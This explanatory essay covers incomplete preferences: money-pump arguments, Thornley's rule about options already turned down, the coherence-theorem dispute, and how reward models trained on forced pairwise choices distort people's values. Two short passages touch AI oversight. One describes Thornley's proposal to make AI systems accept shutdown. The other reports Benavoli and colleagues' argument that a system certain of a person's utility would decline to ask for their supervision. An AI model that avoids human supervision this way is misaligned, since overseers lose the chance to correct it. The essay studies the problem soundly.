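### Being permitted to lose and being forced to

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with someone whose preferences run in a circle. They prefer a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. They start with the full professorship and pay the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 more for the associate post, and another $20 to return to the full one, which leaves them $60 poorer and willing to pay for the same swaps again.

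The professor prefers each new contract even after paying for it, so refusing any swap would go against a preference. The person with the two jobs can keep A+, or swap it for B and stop there, without going against any preference. Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the person to go along with it at every step, and "non-forcing" if they may refuse at some step.

The difference between forcing and non-forcing pumps matters because a money-pump argument is meant to show that the person's preferences are at fault for the loss. If the preferences force the loss, the person can avoid it only by changing them, but if they merely permit it, the person may be able to keep the gap in their preferences and choose more carefully. A non-forcing pump is also a poor way to make money, since the victim may stop at B, leaving the exploiter with a different contract but no profit.

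The person must also know every offer in advance, since anyone can lose to someone who knows more. They can then use backward induction, which means predicting their later choices and taking them into account now. If they give up A+, they will choose between B and A and might take either. They don't prefer either one to A+, and A is worse than A+, so Gustafsson concludes that they should keep A+.

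This caution may seem excessive for someone certain that they would stay in B. Gustafsson argues that a person who ends up with A made their mistake when they gave up A+, because at the later choice they turned down only B, which they did not prefer to A. Whether giving up A+ was rational cannot depend on what they actually do afterwards, so it was a mistake even if they stay in B. But whether it was rational could still depend on what they expect to do, and someone with good reason to expect to stay in B seems to risk very little.

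### A pump that turns caution into a loss

A cautious person avoids the simple pump, so Gustafsson designed another in which caution leads to a loss. Suppose the person has job A, which pays 90 thousand, and knows they will receive up to four offers.

| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job A at 89 thousand | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Job A at 88 thousand | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Job B at 50 thousand | Offer 4 |
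| 4 | Job B at 49 thousand | Job A at 90 thousand |

They have no preference between any of these versions of A and either version of B. They reason backwards from the last offer.

1. At offer 4, they might take either job.
2. At offer 3, refusing could leave them with B at 49 thousand, which is worse than B at 50 thousand, and could not lead to anything they prefer to it. Caution tells them to accept.
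3. At offer 2, they are therefore choosing between A at 88 thousand and B at 50 thousand, and might take either.
4. At offer 1, refusing could leave them with A at 88 thousand and could not lead to anything they prefer to A at 89 thousand. Caution tells them to accept.

They lose 1 thousand a year, although they could have kept the original job by refusing every offer. This money pump is forcing if rationality requires the principle of caution.

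The argument makes several other assumptions. If a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it must also remain under some slight worsening of the other. The person must stay rational, and trust themselves to stay rational, at every point they can reach without an irrational choice. What is rational at each point must depend only on the options they can still reach, a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. The pump must be possible but need not be likely, because Gustafsson thinks the rationality of someone's preferences should not depend on which situations they happen to meet. The argument therefore does not predict that people with gaps lose money in practice.

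### Changing one's mind and making a commitment

John Broome denies that ending up worse off is irrational in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that choosing one career over another also means choosing it over worse versions of the other. Someone who gave up A+ for B has in effect rejected A, the worse version of A+. They may still change their mind and take A, as long as they repudiate the earlier decision. They are in a "puzzling condition" only if they endorse both decisions at once.

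This is a good account of what seems wrong with the two swaps, but it offers little protection against losses, because a person who disowns each decision before making the next could keep losing money for as long as the offers last.

Another reply is that choosing changes a person's reasons. A career usually succeeds only if someone stays in it, so the reasons for choosing a career are also reasons against constantly switching. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that success may require a favourable attitude to what the chosen career offers. Someone who has spent a year in job B and learned to enjoy the free time may no longer be torn between A and B. This reply is much weaker for someone who swaps contracts three times in an afternoon, and Broome doubts that decisions always create value in this way.

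Ruth Chang's version does not require time to pass. She distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from facts about the options, from "will-based" reasons, which people create by committing themselves. When options A and B are on a par, given reasons do not settle the choice. A person can then commit to B, which creates a reason to choose it again. The commitment protects them from the money pump, but it also settles later choices between the two, so a model should now rank B above A. Someone who drifts into B without committing to it has no such reason and may later drift to A.

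### A rule about options already turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a policy that doesn't require the person to change their preferences or reasons. The policy is never to take an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up A+, they may stay in B but may not take A.

Thornley proves that the policy never goes against the person's preferences if those preferences are transitive, the person knows all the offers in advance, and they use backward induction.

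1. Suppose the person has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because it is worse than X.
2. This goes against a preference only if the person prefers Y to Z.
3. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X.
4. Turning down X could therefore lead only to something worse than X. The person would have foreseen this and taken X, so they never face this choice.

The policy also blocks the pump with four offers. The person will not take B at 49 thousand after turning it down at 50 thousand, or A at 88 thousand after turning it down at 89 thousand. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A at 90 thousand or B at 50 thousand. Neither is worse than A at 89 thousand, and A at 90 thousand is better, so a cautious person would refuse.

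*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a similar rule for whole plans. The person may choose any plan that is acceptable among those still available, unless another such plan was better than it at an earlier point. Petersen proves that someone who follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects which options they reach. The proof requires only that the person's preferences contain no circle in which they strictly prefer at least one option to the next, a weaker condition than full transitivity.

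Thornley's policy needs an exception for surprises. Suppose the person gives up A+ for B and the firm offering B unexpectedly closes. The only jobs left are A and a job with the same hours as A that pays 50 thousand. Both are worse than A+, so the policy forbids both, although the person clearly prefers A to the other job.

### Whether the past should matter

Suppose two people with the same preferences each have job B and can swap it for job A. One turned down A+ yesterday, while the other was never offered it. Thornley's policy forbids the swap only for the person who turned down A+. Gustafsson would call the lost chance of A+ a sunk cost, which should not affect what anyone does next.

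The comparison with sunk costs is only partly fair. People who sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket act against their present preferences, but someone who stays in B because they gave up A+ does not. They have to settle the choice somehow, and going by their earlier decision is at least as sensible as tossing a coin.

Decision-tree separability does not rule out the policy either. It implies that taking A would not be irrational, but the person can still reliably decline it. Gustafsson's four offers threaten such a person only if caution requires them to guard against every choice they could rationally make, including those they know they will not make. Much of the case for completeness therefore depends on this demanding form of caution. The requirement is much more reasonable if the person cannot rely on their later self to follow the policy.

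A person could also try to justify the policy by treating "A after giving up A+" as a different outcome from "A", and a worse one. Gustafsson rejects this, arguing that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. But Thornley's policy does not need this distinction, since it only guides choices that the person's preferences leave open.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

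Thornley's policy was part of a wider argument about AI. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had cited "coherence theorems" to argue that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility. These theorems supposedly prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another by its own standards. Thornley argues that none of them proves this.

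- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem state when a utility function can represent someone's preferences, but do not mention losses.
- Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break certain rules can accept bets that guarantee a loss. They put no conditions on preferences.
- The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

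Gustafsson's arguments connect von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions to losses, but they rely on the disputed principles above. The arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they have less force against someone who may rationally have gaps. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) gives a theorem for a setting in which the result of every action is certain and values concern only the state at some final time. These restrictions limit how far the theorem applies to the dispute about gaps, much of which concerns uncertain offers and the relevance of earlier choices.

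### Whether it pays to fill the gaps

John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences by comparing them to a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. Someone who follows this rule gives up a job only for one they prefer. They never swap A+ (job A with a raise) for B, so they can't go on to swap B for A and lose the raise. But if they start with A, they refuse B even when they know that taking it would lead to an offer of A+, so they miss the raise.

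Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents*, give this as a reason to fill the gaps. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. So John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

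Both men would gain if each gave up his veto, because some of their mushroom pizzas would become pepperoni, which both prefer. If one kind of swap comes up more often than the other, they can randomize whether each gives up his veto, with probabilities that keep the expected number of anchovy pizzas the same. The only expected change is then from mushroom to pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an agreement is possible whenever someone prefers one option to another and cannot rank either against a third. Jobs A+, A and B fit this pattern. If no three options fit it, a utility function can already represent the person's preferences. Someone whose preferences do fit it therefore has a reason to commit to a more complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for John and David to ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the agreement.

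Thornley replied that the argument refutes only the rule of keeping what one has. Someone who looks ahead can reject any series of trades that leads to a worse result than another available series, and choose freely among the rest. They will swap A for B if they know A+ comes next, and they don't need to form a preference between A and B to do so. If they do not look ahead, they will not notice that they missed A+, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences.

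Wentworth answered that people can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Suppose that someone who takes B has only an even chance of then being offered A+, and would accept it. If a weekly free hour is worth k thousand a year, taking B has an expected score of 70.5 + 20k, while keeping A scores 90 + 10k. At k = 1, keeping A scores 9.5 more, and at k = 3, taking B scores 10.5 more. Someone who accepts every rate from 1 to 3 therefore has no preference between the two plans, so keeping A is not a mistake.

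This answers Wentworth for plans that the person picks outright, but not for every way of breaking ties. Suppose they toss a coin to decide between keeping A and taking B for good, which gives them an even chance of A or B. If they always took B and accepted A+ when offered, they would have an even chance of A+ or B, which scores 0.5 higher at every rate. A person with gaps can avoid this loss without settling on a rate, by treating the coin toss as another plan and comparing it with the rest.

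### Whether the rule fills the gaps anyway

Thornley's policy may gradually have the same effect as a complete ranking. Suppose the person accepts rates from 1 to 3 thousand per free hour, and so starts with no preference between B and a job with A's hours at any salary between 70 and 110 thousand. If they turn down A's hours at 100 thousand and take B, the policy rules out every job with A's hours that pays less than 100 thousand, which removes most of that range. An observer might conclude that they value a free hour at 2.5 thousand or more.

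However, the person may still take A's hours at exactly 100 thousand if the offer returns, whereas someone who preferred B would refuse. Thornley accepts that the policy could lead to complete preferences after enough choices, but thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

Petersen argues that a person who foresees all the offers loses nothing. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick either. Once it walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred hay. Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the start, because the mule then behaves as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen answers that the same mule might choose water if it faced the choice again.

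Which of them is right depends on the purpose of the model. Petersen's distinction matters for describing someone's values, because a person who chose B may have been equally free to choose A+. Wentworth was discussing Thornley's proposal to make AI systems accept shutdown by giving them no preference between earlier and later shutdown. For that purpose, Wentworth cared about what the system would do, not which plans it could have chosen. Petersen replied that the proposal includes further conditions on how the system acts.

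Petersen accepts that when unforeseen offers bring new options, a person may come to act as if some unranked pairs of options were ranked, but proves a limit on how many pairs this can affect. The proof assumes that options fall into groups, and that two options are ranked against each other exactly when they belong to the same group. Under this assumption, the person always remains free to choose between the best options in different groups.

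Jobs A, A+, B and B+ form two such groups, but a wider list of jobs does not. The person can rank a job with A's hours that pays 60 thousand below both A and B, yet cannot rank A against B. Petersen's guarantee therefore does not cover ordinary cases where the person cannot rank two jobs but could do so after a large enough raise or pay cut in one of them.

How much of the gap remains depends on how many past choices the policy covers. A person who applies it to every job they have ever turned down may have little freedom left after a long career. If they apply it only within a single job search, they regain the whole range in the next search, but they could lose a thousand a year by moving from A+ to B in one search and from B to A in another.

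## Learning people's values from their answers

Most of the models so far assume that the modeller already knows people's preferences. In practice, the modeller often has only a record of forced choices between two options. Standard methods fit a single utility function to this record, so when someone cannot rank two options, the model treats this as a tie, a slight preference or a mistake.

### From choices to numbers

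Welfare economists use people's choices to measure what is good for them. If someone's choices are stable and consistent, a utility function can represent them, and economists use that function to judge how a policy would affect the person. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, calls the ideal behind this practice anti-paternalist, because economists defer to people's own judgments instead of imposing a view of what is good for them.

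Developers of AI systems use a similar method. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many of these picks to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that the person usually has to pick an answer and cannot reply that the two are incomparable.

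People don't always make the same choice twice, so modellers usually fit a formula that predicts how often a person will choose each option. The most common one is the logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher utility. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing that option. When β is 1, the difference in utility between two options is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their shares of the person's choices.

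| Share of choices for A | Share for B | Inferred difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 1% | 4.60 |

The calculation uses only the shares. A 50–50 split implies that A and B are equally good, whether the person was indifferent or torn. A 60–40 split implies that A is better by 0.41, even if the person was torn every time and happened to lean towards A slightly more often.

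The error is visible only if the record includes an improved option. Suppose someone is torn between job B and a better-paid job A, and is still torn when A is improved to A+. They pick A over B half the time and A+ over B half the time, but they pick A+ over A 99% of the time. The first two results imply that A and A+ have the same utility, while the third implies a difference of 4.6. If each question has the same number of answers, the best-fitting utilities mispredict all three shares.

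| Choice | Actual share | Share predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over B | 50% | 68% |
| A over B | 50% | 32% |
| A+ over A | 99% | 81% |

Without the comparison between A+ and A, the model would fit the record perfectly, and the modeller would have no sign that anything was wrong.

### The critique of preferences in AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the field's habit of representing those values with a utility function. One of their objections is that using a single function means assuming people can always weigh their values against each other. For example, someone might be torn between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

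Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then combines the results where they can, leaving some options unranked, and finally decides what to do. This separates how a person ranks the options from what they do when the ranking doesn't settle the choice, a distinction that forced choices hide. They recommend, among other formal tools, representing utilities as ranges, but ranges cannot represent someone who prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, yet is torn between A+ and B and between B+ and A.

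Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) build on this critique in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which surveys 94 alignment papers. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used utility maximisation. These figures support the claim that the approach is dominant. However, the sample was drawn from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, so high percentages were to be expected. The sample also ends in 2024, so it cannot show whether practice has changed since the critique appeared.

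Neither work measures how much damage a forced choice does. Two other recent papers address that question with formal models.

### How a torn person comes to look irrational

Benavoli and colleagues study a person who has two utility functions and must choose between options that the functions rank differently. They assume that the person settles each choice by taking a weighted average of the two functions, and that the weights vary a little from one choice to the next, so the person sometimes reverses an earlier choice. They prove that a program built on a single utility function will model this person as having a complete ranking and making mistakes in following it.

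Suppose one function counts only pay and the other only free time, at 2 thousand for each weekly hour. The person gives each function a weight of about 0.5, which typically varies by 0.05. With equal weights, A+ scores 55.5, while A and B both score 55. The person picks A+ over B only about 55% of the time, because a small shift towards free time reverses the result. But they pick A+ over A every time, because no weights make A score higher. The apparent error rate therefore depends on how strongly the two functions conflict. This can help a modeller distinguish this person from someone who merely overlooks small differences, who would make errors as often between A+ and A as between A+ and B.

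Mistaking conflict for error can affect whether an AI system asks a person before acting. If the system is certain of the person's utility function and thinks the person makes mistakes, it will calculate that asking can only lead to a worse result, so it will not ask. Benavoli and colleagues show that a system that allows for incomparable options does not have this reason to avoid a rational person's supervision. Uncertainty about the utility function can also give the system a reason to ask, since it may learn something from the answer.

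The proof covers only people whose weights vary at random. If someone settles every conflict by taking the better-paid job, their answers will look perfectly consistent, and the modeller will wrongly conclude that they care about little besides pay. This mistake is harder to detect because nothing in their answers looks like noise.

### Conflict and indifference as separate states

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who judges options by several priorities, each with its own weight. They add up the weighted evidence for each of the two options separately, instead of subtracting one total from the other. The person's state depends on two thresholds.

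- If the two totals together are too small, the person is indifferent.
- If they are large enough but the difference between them is too small a share of their sum, the person is in conflict.
- Otherwise the person prefers the option with more evidence.

For the two jobs, suppose a free hour each week counts for 2 thousand, the first threshold is 0.5 thousand, and the second is 25%.

| Comparison | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Difference as a share of the sum | State |
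|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 40 | 0% | Conflict |
| A+ and B | 41 | 40 | 1% | Conflict |
| A+ and A | 1 | 0 | 100% | Prefers A+ |
| A with a raise of 0.1 thousand, and A | 0.1 | 0 | 100% | Indifferent |

The person passes the small improvement test, and the conflict lasts while A pays between about 74 and 117 thousand. The second threshold gives exactly the same preferences as a set of utility functions in which each weight may be up to 25% higher or lower. For two goods, this means accepting any rate from 1.2 to 3.33 thousand an hour. The model therefore specifies such a set with only one list of weights and one number for how far they can vary.

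Flanigan and Si's "indifference" is closer to a discrimination threshold, since it covers any difference too slight to matter. The model also cannot represent someone who weighs a large advantage on each side and finds the two exactly equal. As long as the second threshold is above zero, it classes that person as conflicted.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Some of the evidence that people experience such conflicts comes from interviews that Vijay Keswani and colleagues conducted about kidney allocation. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant thought about what 10 years would mean for a child, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

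Flanigan and Si went through the transcripts of all 20 participants, each of whom had talked through three such choices. They looked for signs of indecision such as going back and forth, hedging, or saying that the choice was difficult. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two of their three choices. This is good evidence that the choices were hard but weaker evidence of gaps, because people also hesitate when they are working out a preference or feel uncomfortable about one they already have. Nobody offered the participants a slightly improved option, such as 21 years instead of 20.

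### What forced answers distort

Flanigan and Si ran simulations to find out how forcing an answer affects the fitted model. Each simulated decision had five patients with five characteristics, and the program, which assumed the logistic model, had to learn how much weight a person gave to each characteristic. The simulated person answered as that model predicts when they had a clear preference, and otherwise settled the case in one of three ways. The table gives the resulting loss as a share of the utility at stake, averaged over 40 sets of true weights.

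| How the person settles undecided cases | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Goes by the most important priority that favours one patient | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, so a program trained on forced answers would usually choose a patient whom the person regards as best or nearly best. The errors in the weights were larger, at 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. For people who went by their most important priority, the learned weight on that priority was too high in 38 of the 40 runs. The program also picked up the bias of people who favoured patients like themselves, even though they showed it only when undecided.

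Whether these distortions matter depends on how the model is used. A developer who wants decent decisions in ordinary cases may accept them, but someone who reads the weights as a statement of what a person values, or who applies the program to rare and extreme cases, has more reason to worry. Benavoli and colleagues call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start". They are right that it discards information, but it can still produce good decisions most of the time.

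### What an "undecided" answer adds

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated person report conflict and indifference. The modeller can learn more from such reports than from a forced choice. Suppose the modeller knows the 25% threshold but not the person's rate of exchange. If the person is forced to choose and picks B over A, the modeller learns only that the rate is probably above 2 thousand an hour. If the person reports a conflict, the rate must be between 1.2 and 3.33 thousand.

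In one set of simulations with moderate indecision, the program's error in the weights fell below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. By 100 questions it was 0.014. With forced answers the error was still 0.16, even though the simulated person settled every case just as the logistic model predicts. Discarding the undecided cases gave an error of 0.34, because those cases are not a random sample. The program learned almost as fast when the person had a single "undecided" button as when they could distinguish conflict from indifference, and estimating the thresholds hardly slowed it down.

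Forced answers did better only when the person was undecided about nearly everything. The simulations also assume that people report their state accurately, apart from some noise, and that the program can adapt its questions to earlier answers. The gains may be smaller with real people or fixed questionnaires.

A more basic limit is that the simulations measure success by how well the program recovers a person's true weights, and someone who thinks there is no correct rate of exchange will not accept that such weights exist. They can still use the result, since the weights and the threshold together define a range, but they should not treat the middle of that range as the person's real view. Flanigan and Si likewise avoid claiming that the person most prefers the option with the highest weighted total.

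### Values that apply across many choices

An "undecided" button does not help with values that concern a whole series of decisions. For example, two kidneys might become available, one after the other, and each could go to either a relative of the person answering or a stranger. The person mainly wants each patient to get one kidney, but also cares slightly about helping their relative.

A person asked about the first kidney alone cannot apply their main value, fairness, because giving that kidney to the relative is fair only if the stranger gets the second. If they give equal weight to both possibilities for the second kidney, the fairness considerations cancel out and only their slight preference for the relative remains. The same happens when they are asked about the second kidney alone. A program that learns from these two answers will give both kidneys to the relative, which is close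 to the worst possible result by the person's own standards.

Flanigan and Si prove that when a value cancels out completely in this way, no number of single comparisons can reveal its weight. They suggest asking people to state their priorities in words first and using comparisons only to find the weights. This adds the problem of turning a phrase like "treat people fairly" into a formula, but people can at least check and correct their list of priorities.

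### The precision fallacy

A modeller who knows that a person's ranking has gaps might still want to fill them. Economists face this problem because real choices are often inconsistent. Thoma gives the example of someone choosing between two flats at the same rent. The first is small and tasteful, with a short commute, but far from nature. The second is large and near nature, but has a long commute and tacky fixtures. The person picks the first after an annoying journey and the second after seeing beautiful pictures of nature in the estate agent's office, although they agree that neither should affect the decision. In another example, the person compares three flats by counting advantages in size, commute and closeness to nature, and their preferences form a cycle, like those over the three jobs ranked by pay, free time and commute.

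The dominant response in welfare economics is preference purification. Economists assign the person stable, consistent preferences, treat choices that depart from them as mistakes, and measure the person's welfare by the purified preferences. Critics object that this assumes an "inner rational agent" whose clear preferences get distorted during decision-making. Thoma agrees that this assumption is implausible, but considers a better defence of purification, that the purified preferences are those the person *ought* to have, given what they care about. If expected utility theory is the correct standard of rationality, people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, so it may seem reasonable to measure their welfare as if they did.

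Thoma calls this inference the precision fallacy. Even if rationality requires the flat-hunter to settle on a ranking, the theory and their present attitudes may not determine which one. They could become consistent by ranking either flat first, and until they do, no fact about what they want makes either flat better for them. The same is true of Allais's lotteries, where a person can restore consistency by becoming more cautious in one choice or less cautious in the other.

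The argument is persuasive partly because Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires completeness, a claim that the replies to the money pump give some reason to doubt. But the argument applies only when the person's attitudes are unsettled, and some inconsistent choices are mistakes, such as choosing a flat because of a false belief about the commute.

Filling the gaps can also cause practical problems. An economist who decides that the person truly prefers the first flat may try to stop them from choosing the second, even though choosing it would not harm them. The economist may also fill the gaps with their own values. Thoma notes that writers on nudges (small changes in how options are presented) tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier food. Thoma also notes that one formal method of purification in effect treats people as neutral about risk.

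Training on forced comparisons can fill gaps in a person's priorities in the same way, even if nobody intends it. In the kidney simulations, the bias towards similar patients determined the result where the person's priorities did not, and the fitted weights did not show this.

### Leaving the ranking incomplete

As Thoma reports, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an alternative measure of welfare in 2009 that leaves some options unranked. It ranks one option above another when the person consistently chooses it over the other across different circumstances. If the choices vary and the economist cannot identify a clear mistake, the options stay unranked. On this measure, someone who takes job A on some days and job B on others, but always takes A+ over A, is better off with A+ than with A, while A and B are unranked.

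The measure provides less guidance than a complete ranking, but Bernheim and colleagues have used it to assess the default options in pension plans. Its results depend heavily on which choices count as mistakes. If an economist recognises very few, the ranking will have many gaps, but recognising many can bring back the outside values that the method was meant to exclude.

The other option is to fill the gaps openly. A government might decide to favour people's health where their own interests leave a choice unsettled. Thoma does not rule this out, but thinks it should be transparent and under democratic control, because the result no longer measures only what people want for themselves.

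Even a well-meant decision of this kind can take away someone's chance to decide for themselves what kind of person to be. Raskoff's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* describes a person torn between two careers whom others nudge into law. That person may drift into the profession without ever deciding that it suits their values, or come to prefer it only because they are already in it. This objection is strong for careers and medical treatment. It is weaker for a cafeteria, which has to put some food at eye level, and where few people would want to decide who they are by choosing between oatmeal and pancakes.

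### The case for forcing a choice

The simplest defence of forced choice is that somebody has to decide. A kidney can go to only one patient, and a doctor who is torn between two patients still has to choose. If a program will have to make that choice, it seems sensible to ask people what they would choose in its place. A forced answer may also reveal a slight leaning that an "undecided" option would hide.

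A program needs some way to choose, but that doesn't mean it should learn from forced answers. A hospital could record where people are torn and apply a separate rule in those cases, such as a lottery or priority by waiting time, which people could debate openly. If the program instead learns from forced answers, its rule for those cases will be whatever habits people fell back on when undecided.

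The second defence is that people may choose "undecided" to avoid the tiring and unpleasant work of thinking hard about two patients. A program that treated every such answer as a conflict would sometimes mistake fatigue for conflict. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people may overuse the option for this reason, which would make their simulations too favourable. The concern is realistic, since in the headset experiments the people who postponed choices also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness.

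A modeller can reduce the problem by asking people to pick an option first and then say whether they had a clear preference, so that pressing "undecided" no longer saves them a decision. The easy comparison of A+ with A, from the small improvement test, also helps because someone who reports being torn between those two is probably not paying attention.
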